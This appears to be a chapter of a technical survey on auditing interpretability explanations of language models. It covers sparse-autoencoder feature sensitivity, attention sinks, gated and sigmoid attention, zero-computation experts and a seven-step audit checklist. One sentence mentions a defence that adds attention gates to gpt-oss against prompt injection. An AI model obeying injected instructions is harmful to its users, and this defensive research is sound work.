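A feature that stands for part of a text's meaning should stay active when the wording changes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) call this property *sensitivity* in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had language models write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, and many features that looked interpretable often failed to activate on the new texts. Human reviewers confirmed that the new texts in these failures resembled the originals.

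Huang and colleagues apply the idea to paraphrases. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on a paraphrase $x'$, given that it is active on the source text $x$:

$$S_i = P\big(f_i(x') > 0 \mid f_i(x) > 0\big).$$

The experiments used TopK autoencoders trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features and $k$ set to 32, 64 or 128. Each of the nine combinations had three training runs. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning. The table shows averages over the three dictionary sizes. Rare features are those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of the vectors in a separate sample.

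| $k$ | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a gap below 0.01 between the last selected and first rejected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size made little difference, with averages of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570. Reconstruction improved as sensitivity fell. In the largest dictionary, squared error dropped from 1.35 at the smallest $k$ to 0.89 at the largest, so someone choosing $k$ by reconstruction alone would pick the setting with the least reliable rare features.

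Dictionary size may matter more in other models. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionary size increased across seven kinds of autoencoder. In Huang and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-9B, quadrupling the dictionary while keeping $k$ at 64 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.672 to 0.647.

Huang and colleagues explain the effect of $k$ by the margin. A paraphrase shifts all the scores slightly, enough to reorder features close to the cutoff. They sorted the selected features into eight equal groups by margin. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1 percent dropped out on the paraphrase, and their average rank fell from 120 to 156. In the farthest group, 0.6 percent did.

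The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs. They therefore seem to include selected features that the ReLU had already zeroed, so the rate for active features may not be 94.1 percent. The sensitivity figures count only active features, but for rare features at the largest setting they are based on about 918 cases per autoencoder.

Sensitivity may have fallen because a larger $k$ makes the same features less reliable, or because it adds weak features to the list while the strong ones stay as reliable as before. In the second case, the extra features are mostly accidental selections. Measuring the sensitivity of only the 32 highest-scoring features in an autoencoder with $k = 128$ would help distinguish between these explanations.

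A drop-out can be correct. One source text mentions a brother's "favorite color", which the paraphrase changes to "most cherished color". One feature ranked 128th on the source and 205th on the paraphrase. If that feature responds to the word "favorite", it should switch off. Huang and colleagues accept this, and treat sensitivity as a test of reliability that can't determine what a feature means.

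The test's averages also leave out almost three quarters of the features that ever fired in the largest autoencoder, because 8,758 of those 11,892 features fired too rarely even to be classed as rare. The omitted features are the most specific ones, which an auditor may most want to cite.

The other limit is that the autoencoders were trained on single-token vectors, but the test encodes the average of all the token vectors in a text. In one measurement, rare features that were active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase 69 percent of the time, but they were also active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text 45 percent of the time. The second rate is very high for features that are active on at most 5 percent of vectors in the sample. Averaging probably activates some features whatever the text is about. An auditor should therefore report the rate on unrelated texts alongside the sensitivity,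 and preferably run the test at the token that the explanation concerns.

This baseline also changes how impressive the paper's repair looks. During training, Huang and colleagues add a penalty for each feature $i$ that is active on the source,

$$\lambda \max\big(0,\ \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big),$$

where $B(x')$ is a smooth average of the eight scores just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. The penalty pushes the feature's score above those of the competitors most likely to displace it. On 1,712 new text pairs, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 percentage points, and reconstruction hardly changed. In the measurement with unrelated texts, however, the rate on the true paraphrase rose by 6.5 points and the rate on unrelated paraphrases by 5.5. Most of the improvement there comes from features firing more often in general. In Gemma-2-9B, the penalty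 lowered sensitivity by 0.8 points.

### Quotas per token, per batch or not at all

Other designs do not require a fixed number of active features for each token. BatchTopK sets one quota for a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from token to token, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes. JumpReLU has no quota. Each feature has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$ and is active only if $a_i > \theta_i$, much like the separate cutoffs for text filters. Suppose the three highest scores are 5, 4 and 3 on token A and 1, 0.5 and 0.2 on token B.

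| Design | Rule in this example | Active on token A | Active on token B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | two highest on each token | 5, 4 | 1, 0.5 |
| BatchTopK in training | four highest on both tokens together | 5, 4, 3 | 1 |
| JumpReLU | all scores above 2 | 5, 4, 3 | none |

TopK drops a feature that scores 3 on token A and keeps one that scores 0.5 on token B. After training, BatchTopK often replaces the batch quota with a single threshold estimated from data. A token's active features then no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch, and a token can have no active features. The margin to report is the distance between a feature's score and that threshold, or $\theta_i$ for JumpReLU.

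Features close to the boundary are still a problem in autoencoders that use thresholds. Huang and colleagues found that, in a public JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, 61.8 percent of the active features nearest their thresholds became inactive on a paraphrase, compared with 1.5 percent of those farthest away. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports that, in JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma-3-27B, the features active on both an English sentence and its paraphrase made up 63 percent of those active on either. If the sentence and its paraphrase activate equally many features, about 77 percent of the features active on one are also active on the other.

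A fixed quota may help an autoencoder find the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a fourth design recovered 7 to 9 percent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a fixed quota leaves less room to rebuild the vectors from the wrong features. But the artificial data suits TopK, because the number of active features has a standard deviation of only about 4, and real tokens may vary much more. Their tests on real activations showed no sign that TopK kept its advantage.

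### Features that fire on many tokens

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that fire on a large share of tokens merely fill the quota. They took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified its *dense* features, those active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They removed the directions of these features from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. If dense features only filled the quota, new ones should have appeared, but almost none did. When the researchers instead removed the same number of non-dense features, the new autoencoder still had many dense ones. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model's own activations.

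These features often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Feature values can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. We learn little from finding that one of the pair is active on a token, but which one is active, and how strongly, may be informative.

Many dense features have an identifiable role. Some track the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or text. Others raise or lower the probability of words with a given first letter. One of these, in layer 25, fires on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 words it affects most begin with R. Another group points in directions that hardly affect which word comes next. Removing one pair from this group changed how evenly the model spread probability over possible next words, but removing others had a negligible effect.

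The meaning of another group of features, a pair in layer 12, changes with the text. The two features seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one feature or the other and had a language model judge which feature's examples the output resembled. The share of unclear judgements was 4.3 percent when the examples came from the same text and 71.1 percent when they came from other texts. A fixed label for either feature would therefore be wrong on most texts, even though the feature affects what the model writes.

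An auditor shouldn't discard dense features, but the mere fact that one is active is weak evidence. A feature that fires on half of all tokens gives $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of information by being active, compared with 7.6 bits for one that fires on 0.5 percent. For a dense feature, the explanation should include how far its activation is from its average.

### Labels for features without a meaning

Autoencoders produce numbered features, and researchers usually have a language model write the labels, which adds another forced choice. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the model receives ten documents that activate a feature and ten that don't, and must name the common attribute that causes the activation, whether or not one exists. Simpler methods also force a label. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026)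 labels each feature with the five tokens that activate it most. This produced labels for 99.0 percent of 131,072 features, and the remaining 1 percent had never fired.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how informative labels are by training TopK autoencoders with $k = 32$ on Pythia language models with random weights and 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they randomised all the weights, and in one they kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent words at the input. As a control, they replaced the embeddings in a trained model with fresh noise each time a word occurred.

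A language model labeled 100 features per autoencoder, then tried to use each label to distinguish texts with the feature's activating tokens marked from texts with other tokens marked. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The control scored close to 0.5, but in the larger models the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones.

| Network | Examples of what activates the feature | Label, shortened | Score |
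| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | "Kre" in names such as Kreber and Kregen | words starting with "Re", often indicating repetition or return | 0.961 |
| Random, trained embeddings | "hand", often in "on the other hand" | body parts or objects held in the hand | 0.917 |
| Random, trained embeddings | "unted" in "undaunted" and "haunted" | the token "ol" as part of various words | 0.926 |
| Noise control | unrelated tokens | various tokens with no prominent pattern | 0.497 |

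The first label is wrong, even though the model is trained and the score is the highest in the table. A label can score well without being right, as long as it helps distinguish the feature's tokens from arbitrary ones. In the last row, the language model's answer was that it found no pattern, but the pipeline still recorded that answer as a label.

Random networks can have features with accurate labels because they still turn the same word into similar vectors each time. An autoencoder can then learn to detect single words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. With $p_t$ the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

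$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

Features stayed concentrated on a few tokens at every depth in random networks, but spread across more tokens with depth in trained ones. Some features in the trained networks fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Such a feature is better evidence that the network learned something than a high score alone is.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They scored each feature's label by how often a language model could use it to tell 50 texts that activate the feature from 50 that don't. Labels for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B scored 0.90 after normal training and 0.88 when every feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Labels from the randomised versions included "terms related to measurements and quantities".

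This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears from the two scores. A label describes when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and training could change the encoder freely in the version that scored 0.88. The limit on the directions is also loose. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to some unrelated direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

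Freezing the encoder at random values is a fairer test of labels. Only about 30 percent of the resulting features scored above 0.7, so normal training does produce features that are easier to describe. But 30 percent is still high enough that a score of 0.75 is not sufficient reason for an auditor to trust a single label.

A label that is accurate on English text may be inaccurate in other languages or scripts. Karne tested features whose labels described content and which had activated on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of its translation. These features failed to activate on the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. They also failed up to 1.35 times as often on Serbian text in Cyrillic as on the same words in Latin script. So if a "deception" feature doesn't activate on a Serbian text, that is poor evidence that the model represents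 no deception there.

### Before citing a feature

Before citing a feature labelled "weighing alternatives" as a reason for a model's answer, an auditor should record how the feature was selected: its score, how far it was from switching off, the number of active features compared with $k$, and the share of tokens on which it fires. As with experts, the auditor should also record the scores of the candidates just below the cutoff.

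A feature that seems to represent reasoning may only detect a word such as "but". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that earlier methods would have linked to reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text. This selection is also a forced choice, because it returns 100 features even if none represents reasoning. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text without reasoning. This was enough to activate between 45 and 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination.

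For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts that activated them without containing any reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them. No feature passed all the tests, but this standard is strict because the language model was searching for failures. A feature that fails on one contrived paraphrase may still activate on ordinary ones. An auditor should measure the failure rate on paraphrases written without looking at the feature.

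Two sets of rewritten texts can help show whether a feature follows meaning or particular words. One set changes the key words but keeps the meaning, and the other does the reverse. A feature that follows the words can still belong in the explanation, but its label should name those words, not "weighing alternatives".

The label needs a separate test on new texts, including some that activate the feature only weakly. The auditor can compare the label's score with the scores for features from an autoencoder whose encoder is random and frozen. The labelling process should also be able to reject a feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model rate how consistent a feature's examples are, and instructs it to reject features that mix unrelated meanings and to be wary of vague labels such as "context words".

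None of these checks shows that the model uses the feature. The selection happens inside the autoencoder, and the model runs the same way whether or not the feature makes the list. To test for an effect, the auditor can change the model's own vector $z$ along the feature's direction,

$$z' = z - (f_i - \bar f_i)\, d_i,$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average value over other texts. This leaves the rest of the vector intact, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If the answer stays the same with the average but changes when the auditor subtracts all of $f_i d_i$, the feature's role is structural.

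The auditor should repeat the test on features just below the cutoff, using their raw scores in place of $f_i$ and their average raw scores in place of $\bar f_i$. If these rejected features affect the answer as much as the cited feature does, the cutoff doesn't justify citing that feature and omitting the others.

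## Giving the component a way to choose nothing

Ablating a choice shows whether the model depends on it, but not whether the component would have made it if it could have chosen nothing. Developers now build null options into some attention and mixture-of-experts layers, usually to make models more accurate, stable or efficient. Their comparisons of models with and without null options also work as experiments on forced choices. If a choice disappears once a model can abstain, the original component was probably forced to make it.

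### Adding a term to the softmax denominator

The smallest change adds one to the denominator of the softmax, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_l e^{s_l}}.$$

This is equivalent to adding a key with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. Suppose ten keys all score −4. Ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.1. With the extra key, each gets about 0.015, and the total weight on the ten falls to 0.15. If all ten score 4 instead, ordinary softmax still gives each 0.1, but their total with the extra key is 0.998. The total therefore depends on the overall level of the scores.

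The total also depends on the length of the text. A hundred keys that each score −4 get a total of 0.65, and a thousand get 0.95. So a head could be quiet on a short text and active on a long one even though neither contains anything relevant. An auditor should only compare totals from texts of similar length.

Gu and colleagues cite two groups who found that adding one to the softmax denominator weakens the attention sink on the first token. One of the groups noted that sinks may then appear on other early tokens.

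The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, replace the one with a term that each head learns:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_l e^{s_l}}.$$

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this lets a head pay no attention to any token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the share belonging to $b$ and doesn't rescale the rest. The weight missing from a row of the attention map is therefore the share that the head gave to no token.

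*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* compares ordinary attention with this design in models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. The learned sink score raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks by 0.7 to 0.9 points. At 1 billion parameters, however, the whole gain comes from one benchmark of yes-or-no questions, on which the ordinary model scored 47 percent, worse than guessing. Without that benchmark, the ordinary model leads by 0.5 points. These results are better evidence of similar accuracy than of an improvement.

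A learned sink score doesn't always replace the sink on the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b still has a sink and massive activations at the BOS token. The sink's strength rises and falls between layers, possibly because alternate layers can attend only to nearby tokens. The paper hypothesizes that heads still use the BOS token to add a constant vector to their output, which the learned sink can't do because it has no value vector.

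Gu and colleagues' small models cast some doubt on this explanation. Their extra key with a zero value vector couldn't add a constant either, yet it replaced the first token as the sink. The score of their extra key depends on the attending token, while $b$ is the same for every token. A gpt-oss head may therefore use the BOS token when the threshold has to vary with the attending token. The models also differ greatly in size and training, so this is only a possibility.

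### Gates on the output of a head

A gate leaves the softmax alone and shrinks the head's output afterwards. With $x_i$ the vector of the attending token and $w$ a learned vector, the simplest version is

$$o_i' = g_i \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad g_i = \sigma(x_i \cdot w).$$

The head outputs almost nothing when $g_i$ is close to zero. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared many versions of this gate in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. The most effective version has a separate gate for every number in the head's output. It cut the average attention weight on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent.

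Some of the other versions work as controls, because they add a gate but restrict when it can close.

| Gate | Average weight on first token | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One gate for each number in a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gates on the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Gates that are the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
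| Gates that can't fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The last row is the most useful for an auditor. Its gates add nearly the same components as the most effective version, but they can't shut off a head's output, and the sink stays almost as strong as in the model without gates. Closing a gate on a value vector blocks that value for every later token, so a head can't use the gate to abstain at one token and still read the same value at another. These results suggest that most of the first token's weight comes from heads that need to abstain at some tokens and not at others.

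The gates that can't fall below 0.5 still achieve almost half of the best version's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate making the path from value vectors to output nonlinear, which is unrelated to abstaining. Lower perplexity is therefore not evidence that forced choices were hurting the original model.

The best version raised accuracy on MMLU from 58.8 to 60.8 percent and on mathematical word problems from 52.9 to 55.3 percent. In a separate test on long texts, a smaller gated model and its ordinary counterpart scored almost the same (79.8 and 79.5) at 32,000 tokens, the length they were trained for. After an adjustment that extended both to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ordinary one scored 31.7. A gate for each number adds 201 million parameters to the larger model, while a single gate per head adds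 1.6 million. The extra running time is below 2 percent.

Gates can make an attention map harder to interpret. The softmax comes before the gate, so the weights still add up to one even when the head is silent. In an ordinary model, a silent head can usually be recognized because most of its weight is on the BOS token. A gated head depends less on the BOS token to stay silent, so its weight can fall on ordinary words and look like a meaningful pattern. If the gate $g_i$ is 0.02 and a word's weight $A_{ij}$ is 0.70, only 0.014 of that word's value vector reaches the output. Plotting $g_i A_{ij}$ instead of $A_{ij}$ accounts for this reduction.

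Qiu and colleagues report an average gate value of 0.116 for the most effective version, but this doesn't mean that heads abstain 88 percent of the time, because the model can compensate for small gates with a larger output matrix. An auditor should therefore compare a gate with its usual value in the same head, or measure the length of the gated output directly.

### Weights that don't have to add up to one

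Sigmoid attention scores each token independently:

$$a_{ij} = \sigma(s_{ij}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}}.$$

When a sigmoid sets each attention weight separately, ten keys that each score −4 get a weight of about 0.018 each, and their total can stay at 0.18 instead of 1. Gu and colleagues used this to test whether softmax's fixed total causes attention sinks. They trained small models with softmax, with sigmoid weights, and with sigmoid weights divided by their sum.

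| Attention weights | Heads with a first-token sink | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4% | 3.70 |

The two sigmoid models use the same function and differ only in whether the weights must add up to one. The sink appears only in the model where they must. To measure sinks in the other model, Gu and colleagues divided its weights by their sum after training, so the 0.4 percent doesn't just reflect smaller weights. In models with 1 billion parameters, 45.1 percent of heads had a sink with softmax and 2.5 percent with sigmoid. The sigmoid model's loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 compared with 3.07.

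Sigmoid weights are never exactly zero, and their total grows with the length of the text. A thousand keys that each score −4 have a total weight of 18. Rectified attention avoids this by turning low scores into exact zeros. Ran-Milo, who proved that softmax needs a sink on the trigger task, also trained a single-layer model on that task, replacing only softmax with ReLU. The model was about as accurate as the softmax version and put almost no weight on the first position.

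Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, apply the idea to language models with 340 million parameters. Their rule is

$$a_i = \frac{\max(0,\ e^{s_i}-1)}{\sum_l |e^{s_l}-1|}.$$

Any key that scores below zero gets no weight, so a head can ignore the whole text. Models that used this rule had no attention sinks, performed as well as softmax models on standard benchmarks, and produced attention maps with 47 percent sparsity.

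A zero under this rule is easy to interpret, but a small positive weight is not, because the rejected keys still count in the denominator. A key that scores 2 gets a weight of 0.42 next to nine keys at −4 and 0.06 next to 99 of them, although its score indicates the same relevance in both cases. As with the added one, an auditor needs to know how many candidates there were to interpret the weight.

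*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) lists other designs, including a learned filter on the softmax weights and gates on the value vectors.

### Extra tokens that take the weight

Image models can have the same problem with patches of background. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Timothée Darcet and colleagues that identified tokens with unusually large vectors as artifacts in the attention maps of vision transformers. The remedy is to add *register tokens*, learned tokens that belong to no part of the picture and that the model discards at the end. With $P$ the set of patches and $R$ the set of registers, the weights of a head satisfy

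$$\sum_{j \in P} A_{ij} + \sum_{j \in R} A_{ij} = 1,$$

leaving aside the class token. A head can now put its weight on a register when no patch is relevant. But the total is still fixed, and a map of the picture leaves the registers out. Suppose the registers get 0.96 of the weight and the best patch gets 0.01. After rescaling, that patch has the full colour, and the map looks clean because the weight that used to fall on the background is no longer visible.

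The weight moves this way in experiments on language models. When Gu and colleagues put a learned token before every training text, 74 percent of heads had a sink on that token and none had one on the first real token. The massive activations also moved to the learned token. When Sun and colleagues gave each head of GPT-2 its own extra key vector and value vector, most of the attention went to these.

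Extra tokens can do more than absorb attention weight. Gu and colleagues report that removing the learned token after training causes a significant drop in performance. A register can have a value vector of ordinary length, and since it can attend to the patches, that vector can depend on the image. Before counting weight on a register as abstention, an auditor should therefore measure the register's value vector and swap it for the same register's vector from another image. Attention maps should show the registers' total weight next to the picture.

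### Experts that do no work

Mixture-of-experts layers can have a null option too. LongCat-Flash, a model with 560 billion parameters from the Chinese company Meituan, adds *zero-computation experts*, which return their input unchanged. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives the layer's output as

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} R_i(x)\, E_i(x), \qquad S = \mathrm{TopK}\big(R_i(x) + b_i,\ 12\big),$$

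where $R_i(x)$ is the router's probability for expert $i$ and $b_i$ is an adjustable bias that affects only the selection. For a working expert, $E_i$ is a feed-forward network. For a zero-computation expert, $E_i(x) = x$. The router still fills 12 places for every token, but some of the 12 may do no work.

Such an expert saves computation, but it still adds $R_i(x)\,x$, a copy of the layer's input scaled by the router's probability. An auditor who treats selecting this expert as choosing nothing would overlook that contribution.

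The model also can't abstain as often or as rarely as training would otherwise favour. Meituan sets a target of eight working experts per token on average and enforces it in two ways. The first is a controller that changes the bias of each of the $N$ working experts after every training step:

$$\Delta b_i = \mu\left(\frac{8}{12}\cdot\frac{1}{N} - \text{share}_i\right),$$

where $\text{share}_i$ is the fraction of all picks in the batch that went to expert $i$, and $\mu$ sets the speed of adjustment. If an expert gets more than its target share, its bias falls. Once all working experts are on target, they have two thirds of the picks between them, and the zero-computation experts have the remaining third. The second is a load-balancing loss that treats all the zero-computation experts as one group and pushes the picks towards the same two-to-one ratio.

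After about 20 billion training tokens, the average stayed within 1 percent of eight. Meituan explains that without these constraints, the model uses the zero-computation experts too little. The quota therefore causes some of the abstentions, so choosing nothing is itself partly forced.

The quota applies to the average, so the number of working experts can vary between tokens. Its standard deviation grew to about 3, but would be only 1.6 if each of the 12 places went to a working expert independently with a probability of two thirds. So the router treats some tokens very differently from others. Meituan describes the tokens that get more experts as more important in context, but the spread could also come from a simpler property, such as how common a word is.

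An abstention in this model therefore depends on the other tokens and on the budget Meituan chose. If a token gets five working experts, the router has ranked extra computation for it below extra computation for other tokens. With a target of ten, the same token might have received seven. The auditor should report the number of working experts relative to the layer's average, along with the margin between the last zero-computation expert selected and the best working expert rejected.

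At equal average computation, a smaller model with 12 places and an average of eight working experts had a lower validation loss than one that always ran eight. This supports letting computation vary between tokens, but it doesn't show whether the remaining working experts are better explanations of the output. An auditor can test this with the same substitutions used for ordinary expert choices, including a zero-computation expert among the alternatives.

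Training can put similar pressure on attention heads. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* found that a few heads in each layer contribute most of the output and many others contribute almost nothing, with or without an explicit null option. It proposes an extra training loss that penalises uneven average gate values across heads. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.4 points, but the gate values then partly reflect the pressure to use heads evenly, so an open gate is weaker evidence that the head found something relevant.

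### What a retrained model can show

All the comparisons between designs use separately trained models, so the seventh head in layer 12 of a retrained model has no special connection to the seventh head in layer 12 of the original. If the new head abstains on a prompt, that doesn't prove that the old head's choice on the same prompt was forced. The comparisons can show that a design produces forced choices, but not which of the original model's choices were forced.

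The best evidence comes from pairs of models that differ only in whether they can abstain. The two sigmoid models come close, as do the gates with and without a minimum of 0.5. Comparing a gated model with an ordinary one is less conclusive, because the gate also adds parameters and nonlinearity. Training the ordinary model twice from different random starting points would provide a further control. If a pattern appears in one of those runs but not the other, its absence from the gated model is only weak evidence that the gate removed it.

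A choice that disappears when the component can choose nothing may still have been useful. If a head used the BOS token to add a constant vector, the choice would have been structural in the original model, even though a retrained model could produce that constant elsewhere. A choice can also survive because the null option is a poor fit, so its survival doesn't show that the selected item is informative. The BOS sink in gpt-oss-20b persisted despite a learned sink score, but that doesn't mean the BOS token carries information about the text.

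An auditor can use these experiments to decide which choices to suspect. In a softmax model, large weights on the first token are suspect because they mostly disappear when heads can abstain. The auditor still has to run ablations and swaps in the original model to find out whether a particular weight matters to a particular answer.

So far, there is little evidence that null options make models easier to interpret. Qiu and colleagues show that one layer's average weight on the first token fell from 83 to 4 percent, and they include the attention maps, but they don't test whether the remaining weights identify the tokens that the model uses. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* argues that heads without a first-token sink can match queries to keys more precisely. Its evidence for this mechanism consists of attention maps and two-dimensional plots of the query and key vectors.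 Softpick's 47 percent sparsity is the share of entries that are zero, which doesn't show whether the other entries are correct. To test interpretability, researchers would have to remove tokens in matched models with and without a null option, and check whether attributions predict the effects better in the model that has one.

### Existing models and current designs

A finished model needs further training before an added null option means anything. Suppose one head gives its sink a score of 6 and nine other tokens a score of 0, while another head gives its sink −4 and the other nine tokens −10. Ordinary softmax produces the same weights in both heads. If an auditor adds one to the softmax denominator, the first head loses 0.2 percent of its output and the second loses 98 percent. This difference doesn't measure relevance, because it comes from the overall level of the scores, which ordinary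 softmax ignores and training therefore did not fix.

Another option, which takes less work, is to set the first token's value vector to zero, turning the existing sink into an exact null option. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that this has a negligible effect on the performance of existing models. But Cunningham and Cirone found that shrinking the same vector raised perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B, so an auditor should measure the loss of performance in the model being audited before relying on this method.

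By contrast, suppressing the sink removes the head's way of abstaining. Ran-Milo and colleagues weakened the sink in GPT-2 without retraining by setting the model's query biases to zero. The attention weight then has to go to other tokens, so a map from the altered model may contain more accidental choices than one from the original.

Developers can add trained gates to a model that already has a learned sink. *Heads of Security* does this in gpt-oss to make the model more resistant to *prompt injection*, meaning hostile instructions in text the model reads. The gates multiply each token's $e^{s_j}$ by a factor between 0 and 1, while the original sink score stays frozen. If ten tokens and the sink all score 0, the tokens together get 0.91 of the weight. Multiplying each token's $e^{s_j}$ by 0.01 cuts their total to 0.09. Under ordinary softmax, the common factor would cancel and the total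 would remain 1. Su and colleagues list lightweight ways to adapt finished models as a direction for future research.

Several recent open-weight models come with a null option, so an auditor needs to look up the design before drawing an attention map.

| Design | Models | Where abstention appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax | Llama 2 and 3, Qwen2, Qwen3 | Weight on tokens with short value vectors |
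| Learned sink score | gpt-oss, MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4 | Weight missing from the map, plus weight on the first token |
| Gate on the head's output | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 | Low gate values, which the map doesn't show |
| Zero-computation experts | LongCat-Flash | Fewer working experts than average |

In DeepSeek-V4, the first token can still receive substantial attention despite the learned sink, and tokens in gated models may also absorb surplus weight. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* that LongCat-Flash-Lite, a smaller relative of LongCat-Flash from January 2026, uses 2.9 to 4.5 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters on each token, depending on the context.

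## Running the audit and judging its result

The checks for filters, heads, experts and features follow the same order, so an auditor can use the same seven steps for any explanation that depends on forced selectors.

| Step | Cost | Mistake it prevents | Sign that it failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. List the forced selectors | Reading code | Overlooking a choice that had to happen | Recorded weights don't add up to their fixed total |
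| 2. Record scores and margins | One run | Reading a narrow win as a clear one | The saved scores imply a different winner |
| 3. Compare with matched empty inputs | One run per input, reusable | Calling an ordinary winning score high | Two halves of the empty set give different cutoffs |
| 4. Remove the choice | One run per item and replacement | Naming something the model didn't need | The output is identical to the last digit, or the text breaks down |
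| 5. Replace the content, keep the choice | One run per item and donor text | Naming a constant as a reason | Putting back the item's own content changes the output |
| 6. Classify the choice | None | Treating "no effect found" as "no effect" | Verdicts change with the donor texts |
| 7. Report what was discarded | None | Making a selected few look like the whole | The counts don't add up to the original list |

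The list in step 1 should include the explanation tool, because the tool can also force a selection. For example, it may always print ten tokens or rescale every map so that its peak is 1.

### Inputs with nothing to find

An empty input contains nothing relevant but otherwise resembles the input being audited. For a model that flagged an email as phishing, harmless emails of similar length and layout would serve as empty inputs. Length matters because longer inputs have higher winning scores by chance, and layout matters because punctuation and headers can act as sinks.

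Suppose the selector's winning score is $s$ on the real input and $s_1, \dots, s_B$ on $B$ empty ones. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : s_b \ge s\}}{B+1}.$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this formula to compare trained models with randomised ones. With $B$ comparisons, the smallest value the formula can give is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 comparisons and 0.0099 for 100.

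Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, tested attention maps on images of pure noise. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and highlighted every pixel above 0.6, so even a noise image got a highlighted region. An ordinary test of whether that region differed in brightness from the rest of the image produced too many false positives. On a brain scan without a tumour, its p-value rounded to 0.000, while a test that accounted for how the region was selected gave 0.801. A Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to account for the number of possible tests, also controlled the false positives but missed many more real signals than that test did. All these tests compare brightness, so a region can pass without having affected the classifier.

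Noise is easy to produce, but a model may respond to it differently than to any real input, so it is a poor basis for cutoffs. It is better for finding choices that don't depend on content. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) fed models random noise to see which attention patterns appear regardless of the input. Square-shaped patterns did not appear, which suggests that they depend on content.

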